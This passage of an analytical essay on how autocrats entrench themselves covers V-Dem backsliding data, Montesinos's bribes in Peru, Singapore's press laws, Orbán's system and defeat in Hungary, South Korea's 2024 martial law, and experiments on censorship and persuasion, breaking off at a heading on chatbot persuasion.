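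Rulers choose their institutions, which is a problem for all such studies. A secure ruler can safely allow a legislature, and would have lasted without one. Suppose that legislatures have no effect on how long rulers last. Of 100 rulers, 50 are secure and have an 80 percent chance of lasting ten years, while the other 50 are insecure and have a 30 percent chance. Forty of the secure rulers have legislatures, but only ten of the insecure ones do. Then 70 percent of rulers with legislatures last ten years, compared with 40 percent of those without.

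Insecure rulers may also be more likely to create legislatures. Gandhi and Przeworski argue that rulers do so when they fear rebellion or need outsiders to cooperate. If the numbers above were reversed, so that forty insecure rulers and ten secure ones had legislatures, the legislatures would appear to *shorten* a ruler's time in office even though they had no effect. Researchers can adjust for economic growth or past coups, but not for what a ruler privately knows about the plots against him. Knutsen, Nygård and Wig tried to account for rulers choosing when to hold elections, and the short-term danger from elections remained, so I would rely on that finding more than the others here.

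What happens to dictators after they leave office poses a similar puzzle. Guriev and Treisman looked at leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2013 after at least five years in power. Those with no recorded political killings had a 36 percent chance of exile, prison or death within a year of leaving, compared with 86 percent for those responsible for more than 10,000 killings a year. Perhaps mild rule makes leaders safer after they leave, or perhaps mild rulers govern places where successors are mild as well. Guriev and Treisman add that violence might help some rulers never to leave, and those rulers would be missing from the comparison.

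### How many countries are moving towards autocracy, and how many turn back

The fullest data for the years since 2015 come from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which combines ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and country experts into indices between 0 and 1. V-Dem calls a country *autocratizing* when small yearly losses on its electoral democracy index add up to more than 0.1. The term covers both backsliding in democracies and further decline in autocracies. By that rule, Nord and colleagues count 44 countries autocratizing at the end of 2025 and 18 moving towards democracy. The first figure has fallen from a record 50 in 2021, partly because Russia and Turkey left the list once they had become stable autocracies.

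Repression of civil society organisations is the second most common change in the 44 countries, after media censorship. It has worsened in 30 of them, up from 22 of 45 countries a year earlier. Academic and cultural freedom has declined in 28 and the independence of election authorities in 25. These counts show what governments attack most often, which may not be what they attack first, but Nord and colleagues describe freedom of expression as often the first "domino" to fall. That order makes sense for a ruler who expects to cheat later, because censored media are less likely to report it.

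Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to autocratize is more likely to break down than to survive. I think the figures don't support a conclusion this strong. The list omits countries that have recovered, because it covers only those still declining. However, eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined it only in the past two years and may still fail.

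Ten countries are now making what V-Dem calls a U-turn, in which democracy starts to improve within five years of a decline. Nine of them began as democracies. Five of these, including Brazil and Poland, started to improve before democracy broke down, while the other four improved only after a breakdown. Adding the nine to the original 28 gives 19 breakdowns out of 37, or about half. This figure covers only one point in time, and calculating a rate of reversal would require following every decline from start to finish.

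Recovery is also often partial. Poland remains below its 2015 level despite a change of government in 2023. Zambia regained democracy by 2022, but V-Dem classed it as an autocracy again in 2025, though close to the line. Of the eleven declines that dropped off the list this year, Nord and colleagues call only four good news, and five had stalled at a lower level. Among countries that declined from a stable starting point, Hungary's score had fallen furthest, yet Orbán still lost, so an expert rating is a poor guide to whether the opposition can win the next election.

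### Have the experts become too gloomy?

V-Dem's numbers depend heavily on expert judgement. For example, experts judge whether an election was "free and fair", and the top answer allows for irregularities that were "largely unintentional", so two careful experts could rate the same election differently. V-Dem uses a statistical model to correct for harsh and lenient raters, but the correction depends on the assumption that each rater's standards stay the same over time.

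In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng doubt that rulers are entrenching themselves all over the world. Newspapers have written far more about democratic decline in recent years, and raters who read about Hungary and Russia every week may start to see the same decline everywhere. So Little and Meng looked for facts that need little interpretation. They would expect incumbents to win more if entrenchment were spreading, but ruling parties and leaders have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk. Leaders are not evading term limits more often, and constitutional limits on executives have held steady or slightly increased. The evidence on the press is mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer killed.

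V-Dem researchers replied that they had tested their experts for growing pessimism and found none. They also argue that apparently objective indicators rest on many hidden judgements, such as which candidate represents the ruling party. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* offers V-Dem some support, using data from Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy. Participants who had also coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others. This suggests that V-Dem did not pick unusually pessimistic experts, but it cannot rule out pessimism shared by all political scientists. Little and Meng had suggested that many raters live in the United States and absorb the same alarming coverage. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, disputes this account on behalf of Freedom House, which publishes a rival set of ratings.

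*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* tries to combine the two approaches by predicting each country's score from its observable features. It finds no change, or at most a modest decline, in the average level of democracy.

Part of the disagreement is over how to average countries' scores. V-Dem's claim that democracy is back to its 1978 level is based on an average weighted by population, so India counts for far more than Estonia. Little and Meng give each country equal weight, and on that basis V-Dem's index has fallen by only 10 percent from its 2012 peak, back to its 1995 level. Their data also stop around 2021. In V-Dem's newer figures, the fall from the 2012 peak has been statistically significant since 2020, so random measurement error is unlikely to explain it, though this does not rule out bias.

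*What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the closing article of the exchange, leaves open both that raters' standards have shifted and that objective measures miss important parts of backsliding. The second possibility matters a great deal here because informational autocrats deliberately use methods that leave little to count. A tax raid on a newspaper, for example, does not appear in the figures for jailed journalists. Still, Little and Meng's point about elections is strong, because subtle methods are supposed to produce victories, and victories are easy to count. I think both sides can be right if serious entrenchment is happening in a limited number of countries, several of them very large, while incumbents elsewhere keep losing as often as before.

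### The dispute over the United States

The measurement problem is most serious for the United States, which V-Dem stopped classing as a liberal democracy in 2025. Its score on the liberal democracy index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its world rank dropped from 20th to 51st in a single year. Nord and colleagues write that a decline of this size took more than four years under Orbán in Hungary. The score for how far Congress constrains the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61. As evidence, they cite 225 executive orders in a year when Congress passed 49 mostly minor laws, the dismissal of independent inspectors general from at least 17 agencies, and the administration's refusal to obey some court orders.

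Supporters of President Trump defend much of this as the lawful use of power that voters gave him. According to the unitary executive theory, which Nord and colleagues call a fringe doctrine, the president should have sole authority over the executive branch. Dismissing officials who resist him would then make the government more accountable to voters. A Congress controlled by his own party may decline to confront him because it agrees with him. Some restraints still work. Four federal judges ruled against his orders targeting law firms, the Supreme Court has overruled him on tariffs, and organisers were able to hold 2,700 protest rallies on one day in October 2025.

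The coder-bias argument is especially strong for a country whose politics every expert follows, and some of the evidence Nord and colleagues cite comes from trackers run by the administration's critics. The Bright Line Watch comparison predates 2025, so it cannot settle whether experts judged that year fairly. But the dismissals and court rulings are on the public record, and anyone can check them without trusting a rater. The remaining dispute is over how much they should lower a score, and whether the resulting decline is comparable to those caused by military coups, as V-Dem's comparison of one-year declines implies.

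V-Dem's 2025 election scores for the United States carry over from 2024, because its experts reassess a country's elections only in years when it holds them. Nord and colleagues judge the 2024 elections free and fair. The midterm elections of November 2026 will therefore be the first real test of whether the changes in Washington have made the governing party harder to remove.

### When quiet rulers return to open repression

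Guriev and Treisman's killing and prisoner counts end in 2015, and two of their leading examples, Russia and Venezuela, have since become more openly repressive. Russia jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2021, and he died in an Arctic prison in 2024. Days after invading Ukraine in 2022, it introduced prison sentences of up to fifteen years for spreading "false information" about the army. In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded Chávez, said his government had arrested some 2,000 people after the disputed presidential election of July 2024. Under Guriev and Treisman's counting rule, these arrests would probably put him above the threshold of 1,000 political prisoners, which few autocrats of the 2000s exceeded.

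Neither Venezuela nor Russia refutes the theory outright, because Guriev and Treisman wrote in 2019 that informational autocracies could revert to open dictatorship. Venezuela, whose economy collapsed in the 2010s, fits their account of what a slump does to such rulers. Russia fits less well. Guriev and Treisman expected a growing educated class to push such regimes towards democracy in the long run, as happened in Taiwan, but Russia has a highly educated population and moved away from democracy. Russia could still democratise, but that possibility is only weak support for the theory.

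These two cases are not isolated. The number of *closed autocracies*, which hold no multiparty elections for the head of government, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025, partly because of military coups in countries such as Niger. This count understates the change because it excludes Russia and Venezuela, which jail many opponents but still hold elections, so V-Dem classes them as electoral autocracies.

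These reversals make it harder to say why violence fell. Guriev and Treisman favour the spread of higher education as the explanation, and it does correlate with the decline. But the Cold War also ended, human rights groups grew and information technology improved, all within about twenty years, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate using a correlation across countries. If education made terror too damaging to rulers, they should mostly stay with quiet methods, but if foreign pressure was the reason, they could return to terror as soon as that pressure eased.

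El Salvador poses a different problem for the theory. President Nayib Bukele has jailed people on a huge scale in a very public campaign against gangs, and Nord and colleagues describe many of the arrests as arbitrary. He won a second term by a landslide in 2024, despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and his party's legislators abolished presidential term limits the following year. In theory, visible brutality should damage a leader's reputation for competence, but Bukele's reputation seems to depend on it. Most of his prisoners would not appear in Guriev and Treisman's data, because the state holds them as criminals.

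## Case records from Peru, Singapore, Hungary and South Korea

Cross-country figures can show that a country's courts lost their independence, but they seldom show who arranged it or what it cost. Court files, recordings and testimony can show this in the few countries where they exist. Peru's records are unusually good because the man who corrupted its institutions kept receipts for his payments.

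### Peru: what it cost to buy each check

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990, during hyperinflation and a war with the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. The war killed about 69,000 people. In November 1991, an army death squad murdered fifteen people at a party in Lima. Fujimori carried out his self-coup in April 1992, and that July the squad murdered nine students and a professor. A Peruvian court convicted him over both massacres in 2009. The quieter methods became prominent later, after the government captured the insurgents' leader and brought inflation down from over 7,000 percent to about 10 percent.

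Montesinos, the intelligence chief, applied those methods. He bribed judges, politicians and media owners, made many of them sign receipts or contracts, and filmed the meetings so that he could ruin anyone who turned on him. *How to Subvert Democracy*, by McMillan and Zoido, uses the receipts and tapes, along with congressional reports and testimony, to compile the prices he paid from 1998 to 2000, when he was working to get Fujimori a third term.

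| Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| The three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is a guess from incomplete records, but even if it were badly wrong, the television channels would still have received far more. Channel owners were richer than judges, which explains part of the gap. McMillan and Zoido think bargaining power explains more of it. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He had 69 opposition members to choose from, so he could refuse anyone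 who asked for too much. In the Supreme Court he needed only three of the five judges, and by 1997 the government could dismiss 73 percent of the country's judges because they held provisional posts.

He had no such choice with television, because a single popular channel that stayed independent could expose him to the whole country. He had to buy off all of them, so each owner could hold out for a high price. He paid Channel 2 $500,000 a month, and in return it let him review each day's news before broadcast and promised not to mention any candidate without his written approval.

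McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. The other checks also depended on it, since an honest judge who exposed a corrupt one would have struggled to reach the public without it. But the prices Montesinos paid show only what he feared and how much the sellers could extract, and he misjudged at least one danger. He dismissed the newspaper *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, and he didn't buy off its small cable station, Channel N. The family that owned both might have refused him anyway.

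Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Two other congressmen obtained it, and one played it at a press conference on 14 September 2000. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The channels Montesinos had bribed then showed it too, despite his threats. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax that November.

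A leak of this kind doesn't always bring down a government. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma telling officials to manipulate the vote, and Kuchma outlasted the protests. Fujimori was weaker when the Peruvian tape came out. Economic growth had averaged 1.2 percent a year for three years, and many Peruvians had already protested an election they thought he had rigged. Film was also much harder to deny than the newspaper allegations that Montesinos usually dismissed. A politician in Kouri's position today could at least claim that AI had made the footage.

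### Singapore: legal limits and good government

Much of Singapore's system is set out in published law, so no leak could expose it. The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed since 1959, and it too used force early on. In 1963 the authorities detained more than a hundred left-wing politicians and trade unionists without trial. They held one opposition legislator, Chia Thye Poh, in prison from 1966 to 1989. The government had defeated its most dangerous rivals before it came to rely mainly on milder tools.

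Singapore's Newspaper and Printing Presses Act of 1974 requires publishers to renew their permits every year and newspaper companies to issue special management shares, which only people approved by the government may hold. Each management share carries 200 votes on hiring and dismissing directors and staff. Because the government can influence who edits articles, it has little need to censor them. Since 1986 it has also been able to restrict foreign publications that it accuses of meddling in domestic politics. In 1987 it cut the circulation of the *Asian Wall Street Journal* from about 5,000 copies to 400.

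Ministers in Singapore have repeatedly sued opposition politicians for defamation and won large damages. Anyone who can't pay may go bankrupt, and a bankrupt can't sit in Parliament. J. B. Jeyaretnam, who in 1981 became the first opposition candidate to win a seat since independence, lost a later seat this way in 2001. Chee Soon Juan, who led another opposition party, could not stand in 2006 or 2011 because he was bankrupt.

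Since 1988, many voters in Singapore have chosen between teams of candidates instead of individuals. Each team must include someone from an ethnic minority, and the winning team takes every seat in the district. Small parties struggle to find enough credible candidates, and in 2001 the ruling People's Action Party (PAP) won 55 of 84 seats without a contest. In 2025 it won 87 of 97 elected seats with 66 percent of the vote.

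Defenders of Singapore's system have a serious case. Income per person has risen from about $500 at independence in 1965 to more than $80,000, roughly nine in ten households own their homes, and a court jailed a former transport minister in 2024 for accepting gifts. Officials count the votes honestly. Ministers say that defamation suits make their accusers prove serious charges in open court, and that the team rule guarantees minority representation in a country that had deadly race riots in 1964. The team rule can also work against the PAP. In 2011 it let the Workers' Party take five seats at once and unseat the foreign minister. The PAP's share of the vote fell to 60 percent that year, and the government responded by cutting ministers' pay and building more public housing.

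Critics who accept all of this can still ask why such a successful government needs to influence the choice of newspaper editors. In Guriev and Treisman's model, a competent leader spends nothing on manipulation because good results are enough. Singapore's leaders have kept the controls despite good results, perhaps in case of a bad decade or a weaker generation of ministers. The controls also make it impossible to tell how much of its vote the PAP would keep without them.

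### Hungary: how one majority became a system

In 2010, Orbán's party Fidesz and its small ally won 53 percent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without votes from other parties. According to *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (Szelényi, 2026), Orbán told supporters in 2009 that winning and holding power took money, ideology and votes.

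In April 2011 Hungary's governing parties passed a new constitution without any opposition votes. They also put many important subjects, including the boundaries of electoral districts, into "cardinal laws" that only a two-thirds majority can change. An opposition that won an ordinary majority could have formed a government but undone very little.

A new electoral law cut Hungary's parliament to 199 seats. Single-member districts fill 106 of them, with no second round in which opponents could unite behind one candidate. The formula for allocating the rest also credits winning parties with the votes their district candidates did not need to win. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 percent of the vote and 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

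Parliament also enlarged the Constitutional Court, filled the new seats and appointed loyal officials to nine- or twelve-year terms. It forced hundreds of judges to retire early under laws that the EU found to break its rules, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Le Taurillon's *Au lendemain des élections législatives historiques de 2026 en Hongrie*. The head of the Supreme Court, András Baka, publicly criticised the changes. Fidesz replaced his court with a renamed one and ended his term more than three years early, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this had violated his rights.

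Businessmen close to Orbán's government bought up newspapers, websites and broadcasters. In November 2018, several of them gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. The whole network came to about 500 outlets. Reporters Without Borders, cited by Le Taurillon, estimated that Orbán's party controlled about 80 percent of the media market's resources. State advertising kept many of these outlets in business, while critical ones got very little. Montesinos had also used state advertising in Peru, where the state became the largest advertiser.

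Public contracts paid for loyalty on a larger scale. An economist at the Corruption Research Center Budapest, cited by The Irish Times, estimated that between 2011 and 2023, EU-funded contracts with a net value of €19.3 billion went to thirteen of Orbán's associates or were awarded without competition.

### How Orbán lost

On 12 April 2026 a record turnout of nearly 80 percent gave Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 seats, while Fidesz won 38.6 percent and 52 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Orbán had built the electoral system to enlarge his own victories, and it gave Tisza 71 percent of the seats. That majority allowed Magyar to change the constitution and the cardinal laws, which he could not have done with a narrower win.

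Magyar belonged to the Fidesz establishment until early 2024, when he broke with it during a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. His party won 30 percent of the vote in the European elections that June, three months after it formed. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* argues that this result destroyed the impression that nobody could beat Orbán, which had discouraged even dissatisfied voters. By June 2025, 53 percent of people polled thought Magyar would make a competent prime minister, compared with 44 percent for Orbán. Magyar also used his inside knowledge of Fidesz's publicity operation to warn voters about smears before they appeared.

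In the autumn of 2025, Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the EU, ending an important advantage for Fidesz that no Hungarian institution had been able to remove. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz and groups linked to it had spent €9.2 million on such advertising, 87 percent of the Hungarian total.

The party also misjudged its own position. Pollsters aligned with the government kept finding large Fidesz leads, and much of the leadership believed them. This resembles the dictator's dilemma, except that these pollsters faced no terror, and a wish to please their patrons could have been enough to skew their results.

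Political Capital, a research institute specialising in political communication, lists its own warnings about Russian interference among the causes of the defeat, so it may overrate such causes. It acknowledges that propaganda failed partly because voters could see failing public services and falling living standards. Because all these pressures were present in the same election, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

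Voters still had a real choice. International observers found that candidates could campaign freely, but that the ruling party misused public resources and there was no level playing field (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Hungary's parliamentary elections*, 2026). The Irish Times reports that few Hungarians had expected Orbán to give up power without a fight, but he conceded at once.

### What AI-generated campaign material did

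Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that Fidesz used AI-generated material to a degree no other EU country had experienced. The most notorious video showed a girl waiting for her father to come home from war, and then his execution. Two Fidesz pages posted it and drew 714,000 and 842,000 views. Other videos showed Magyar as a puppet of Ukraine's president. A group allied with Fidesz ran fifteen versions of an advertisement in which Magyar took an invented phone call from the president of the European Commission.

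AI also helped the party get around the advertising ban, because the platforms' filters seemed to miss AI-generated videos more often, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026). One page with a few hundred followers ran 380 AI-generated video advertisements about war. Magyar's side used AI much less, but he posted a fake, unlabelled photo of himself in combat uniform, according to an AFP report in The Sun Malaysia, *AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections*.

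The main evidence of its effect is a telephone survey of 1,000 adults that Political Capital ran in late March 2026. It found that 73 percent of social media users had come across manipulative AI content. Of those who had seen deepfakes, 37 percent said one had fooled them and 52 percent said they had been unsure whether a video was real. Ninety percent of respondents called such tools entirely unacceptable in politics.

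These answers measure exposure and attitudes, so they don't show whether the videos changed anyone's vote. Showing that would require comparing otherwise similar voters who did and did not see the videos. The answers probably also understate how many people the videos fooled, because people who never learned that a video was fake could not report being fooled.

Without that comparison, Political Capital has interpreted the result in two ways. In its April paper, it took Fidesz's 36 percent of the domestic vote as a sign that the campaign had a significant impact. In a later study, it concluded that AI material mostly reinforced existing supporters' views and may have made some of them sceptical. Other polling fits the later interpretation better. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, while Fidesz was spreading videos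 meant to raise it. The share might have fallen further without the videos, but they seem unlikely to have had a powerful effect.

An expert interviewed in Global Voices' *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (2026) blames the failure of Fidesz's AI-generated campaigning on poor execution: the party began too early and its images looked poorly made. Better videos might have been more effective. But although AI had made propaganda cheaper, Fidesz's main problem was that most people outside its base no longer believed it.

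### Taking Orbán's system apart

After taking office in May 2026, Magyar's government quickly capped a prime minister's time in office at eight years and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had created to intimidate civil society groups. In July it took the news off public television and radio until it could restore their independence. The main channel showed a black screen with an apology for years of lying. ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky* reports that by November the government had abolished sixteen foundations and taken back assets with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints.

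The fiercest dispute is over President Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's majority had elected in 2024. On 13 July, with Fidesz boycotting the session, parliament voted 139 to 6 for a constitutional amendment that ended his term. The amendment also removed the head of the Constitutional Court and all its judges over 70, and barred anyone who had served three terms in parliament from standing again (Thorpe, 2026, *Hungary's parliament approves constitutional amendment to remove president*). Sulyok signed it but called it an abuse of political power.

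The European Conservative's *Hungarian President Turns to Constitutional Court Over Attempts To Remove Him* reports that he had earlier objected to using constitutional amendments to settle individual cases instead of making general rules. He had also asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law. In *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up Hungary*, Hartwich (2026) criticises Magyar for not waiting for the opinion, since the commission might well have accepted the removal as a justified exception. The age limit for judges also looks uncomfortably like Orbán's forced retirements.

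A constitutional scholar writing for Verfassungsblog (2026) defends the change as exceptional and temporary, arguing that Sulyok had been partial and had failed to respond consistently to earlier attacks on the constitution. Supporters can also point to Poland, where a hostile president has blocked judicial reforms since a new government took office.

The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* offers a useful test for removing officials, based on how much they could obstruct. Hungary's president can delay a law or send it to the Constitutional Court but cannot veto it permanently, so the case for removing him is fairly weak. The case for changing the court's membership is stronger because it can annul laws, but the court is also the institution best placed to restrain Magyar. One analyst told The Irish Times that little now limits him apart from public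 opinion, his own popularity and perhaps the EU.

Still, some of Magyar's changes bind him too, including the eight-year limit. His choice of president also suggests that he wants more than loyalty. In August parliament elected Baka, the judge whom Fidesz had pushed out, to the post (The Irish Times, *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president*, 2026). In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) judges the first four months favourably overall, despite some stumbles.

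On 2 December Magyar announced the start of work on a new constitution and invited public comments on how to draft it. He has promised the constitution and a new electoral law by 2030, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026). The electoral law will be a good test of his intentions, because his own party won 71 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote under the present one.

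### South Korea: six hours of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol was an unpopular leader in a working democracy, with no system like Orbán's and a National Assembly controlled by the opposition. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on television, saying he had to root out "anti-state forces". A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under army control. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members end martial law, so Yoon's attempt depended on whether soldiers and police could stop members from voting.

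Thousands of citizens gathered outside and some blocked military vehicles. Legislators climbed the fences to get past the police, and their staff barricaded the doors with furniture. The 190 members who made it inside included 18 from Yoon's own party. At about 1 a.m. they voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn.

The soldiers could have prevented the vote, but many held back. The Capital Defence Command delayed the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody had explained the purpose of the flight. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, said that the defence minister and then Yoon had told him to drag people out of the chamber. He thought the order was illegal and did not carry it out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

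Yoon denied giving such orders, and the officers spoke after the attempt had failed, when each had good reason to play down his part. They also followed some orders, since troops flew in, broke windows and entered the building. But the Constitutional Court accepted the officers' account in broad terms when it removed Yoon in April 2025. It found that the Assembly could vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Arguments about replacing such people with AI depend largely on cases like this.

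### What each ruler depended on

| Country | What the ruler relied on | What went wrong for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Secret payments and silence from every major channel | An employee took a tape, and an unbought channel showed it |
| Singapore | Good results, plus legal limits on the press and opposition | Nothing so far |
| Hungary | A belief that Orbán could not lose, and rules that needed two-thirds to change | A former insider won two-thirds under those rules |
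| South Korea | Soldiers and police stopping a vote within hours | They hesitated, and legislators voted |

In all three countries where the ruler fell, people who had worked for him did decisive damage, but they also needed an institution he did not control. Pinchi's tape might never have become public without the opposition congressmen and Channel N, Magyar needed an honest vote count, and the Korean officers' delays mattered because the Assembly had the legal power to end martial law. A ruler who wanted to prevent a repeat would therefore have to secure both the staff and the institutions, which is much harder than securing either one.

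The cases also differ in how quickly the rest of the system collapsed. Montesinos's network depended on secrecy, so one tape endangered everyone in it. Orbán's appointees and laws were still in place after he lost, and only Magyar's own two-thirds majority made it possible to remove them quickly. If Magyar had won only 120 seats, he would have become prime minister with most of Orbán's system intact.

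These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often any of this happens. Three ended in the ruler's fall, which may make such systems look more fragile than they are, and records like Montesinos's usually become public only after a regime collapses. Hungary belonged to the EU, which withheld more than €16 billion over the rule of law, and South Koreans remembered earlier military governments. A ruler without those constraints might have survived the same mistakes. Explanations written after the event also tend to make the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Until early 2024, Orbán's four consecutive election victories looked like strong evidence that his system would last.

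## Experiments on censorship, propaganda and AI persuasion

An experiment can separate causes that were hard to tell apart in Hungary's 2026 election. Researchers choose at random who receives a message or gets past a censor. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so any later gap between them probably comes from the message or the uncensored access. In a *natural experiment*, something the researchers don't control, such as the position of a transmitter, divides people into groups almost as well as random choice does.

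Most such studies are short, though, and a precise measurement of a ten-minute conversation is weak evidence about ten years of state television.

### What one independent source can change

Russia elected a new parliament in December 1999. The government's party, Unity, was about three months old, and the state's television channels promoted it heavily. NTV, the only national channel independent of the government, was far more critical. About three-quarters of Russians could receive NTV, and which towns could receive it depended partly on the location of transmitters inherited from a Soviet educational channel.

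*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared election results in similar places with and without NTV's signal. Where people could watch NTV, Unity's vote share was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined share was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower.

Towns with a transmitter might have disliked the government anyway, so the three economists looked for the same pattern in the 1995 election, before NTV had this reach, and did not find it. The 1999 effect is still probably larger than it would be in most elections, because the government's party had been founded that autumn and voters had no habit of supporting it. In April 2001 Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over NTV.

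A blocked website takes effort to find, unlike an independent channel on the family television. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether Chinese students would make that effort if they were given free software for getting around the censors' firewall. Some students received the software, while others stayed behind the firewall as usual. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 with 1,400 university students in Beijing, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

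Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Nearly half never activated the software, and almost none of the rest used it to read blocked foreign news. Chen and Yang then encouraged some of the students to read it by temporarily paying them for correctly answering news quizzes whose answers were in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading after the payments stopped, and nearly a quarter of them later paid to keep the software. According to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), in 2016 some of them read about the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese media barely mentioned.

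The reading changed what students knew and believed. They became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. But they passed on little of what they learned to their friends, and Chen and Yang concluded that the censorship system could survive even if many more citizens were able to get around it. Students in Beijing are hardly typical of China, but if they aren't curious about banned news, most other people are probably even less curious. The study also measured attitudes and intentions, so it cannot show whether better-informed students would join a protest.

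### Which posts Chinese censors remove

Chinese censors let through a surprising amount of criticism. To find out what they do remove, King, Pan and Roberts opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), including blogging sites that carried 87 percent of the country's blog posts. Between April and July 2013, their team wrote and submitted 1,200 different posts to see which would disappear.

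Some posts discussed events that had drawn crowds or might, such as a protest by villagers in Panxu after officials took their land for a golf course. Others discussed ordinary political news, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. Within each topic, some posts supported the government and others attacked it. The same people wrote all the versions, using the same keywords, so differences in style or vocabulary could not explain the results.

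Censors were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to remove posts about the crowd events than posts about other news. Whether a post praised or criticised the government made no clear difference, even when it named senior leaders.

King and colleagues suggest that the government tolerates criticism because it is useful. Leaders in Beijing can use complaints about corrupt local officials to decide whom to replace before anger spreads. This is one way out of the dictator's dilemma, since the ruler keeps the information and blocks only the coordination. Chen and Yang's results suggest that tolerating criticism is also safe because few people look for more damaging information.

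The experiment also showed that censorship relied heavily on people. Two-thirds of the sites used software to hold back some posts for inspection, and this software held back 40 percent of everything the team submitted. But it mostly matched keywords, so it was poor at telling a protest from a policy debate, and it held back slightly more posts in favour of the government than against it. Human censors then corrected the mistakes. King and colleagues set up their own social media site to learn how the censorship process worked, and their software supplier advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this they estimated that Chinese internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting those in government.

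A language model can interpret a post far better than a keyword filter can, so AI could plausibly replace the labour of reviewing posts. The companies' reluctance to censor might be harder to overcome. Privately owned sites held back fewer posts than government ones because they wanted to attract users and because their staff did not risk immediate dismissal for a mistake.

These results cover only four crowd events and describe what censors did in one summer more than a decade ago. They do not show how the censorship affected readers, and a government can change its censorship rules without announcing it.

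### When voters forgive a candidate who breaks the rules

Informed voters check a ruler's power only if they act on what they know. Most Americans tell pollsters that democracy matters to them, but they can say so without giving anything up. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) therefore made people choose between democracy and other things they wanted.

Researchers showed pairs of invented candidates to a nationally representative sample. The candidates differed in party, policies and background, and some also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in that party's strongholds. Because the positions were assigned at random, the researchers could measure how many votes candidates lost by taking each one.

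Graham explained in the Niskanen Center's *Why do Americans accept democratic backsliding* that only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles ahead of their party and policy preferences. When the candidates were further apart on policy, switching candidates meant giving up more, and fewer voters switched.

The second test was a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for Congress. The Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter the evening before the vote and still won. Many people had already voted by post, so only those who voted on the day could punish him.

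In a close race, a small fraction of voters could remove a ruler by switching sides. A candidate heading for 52 percent of the vote loses if slightly more than 2 percentage points switch to the other side, or about one supporter in 25. A ruler who has tilted the rules so that 45 percent is enough to win would lose only if far more supporters switched.

The survey probably makes voters look more willing to punish undemocratic candidates than they are. Participants read the undemocratic position stated as fact, whereas a real candidate would deny it or call it reform. Graham and Svolik's results suggest that propaganda could keep most supporters loyal by persuading them that the other side would be worse, without having to convince anyone that breaking the rules is good.

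### How far a conversation with a chatbot moves voters

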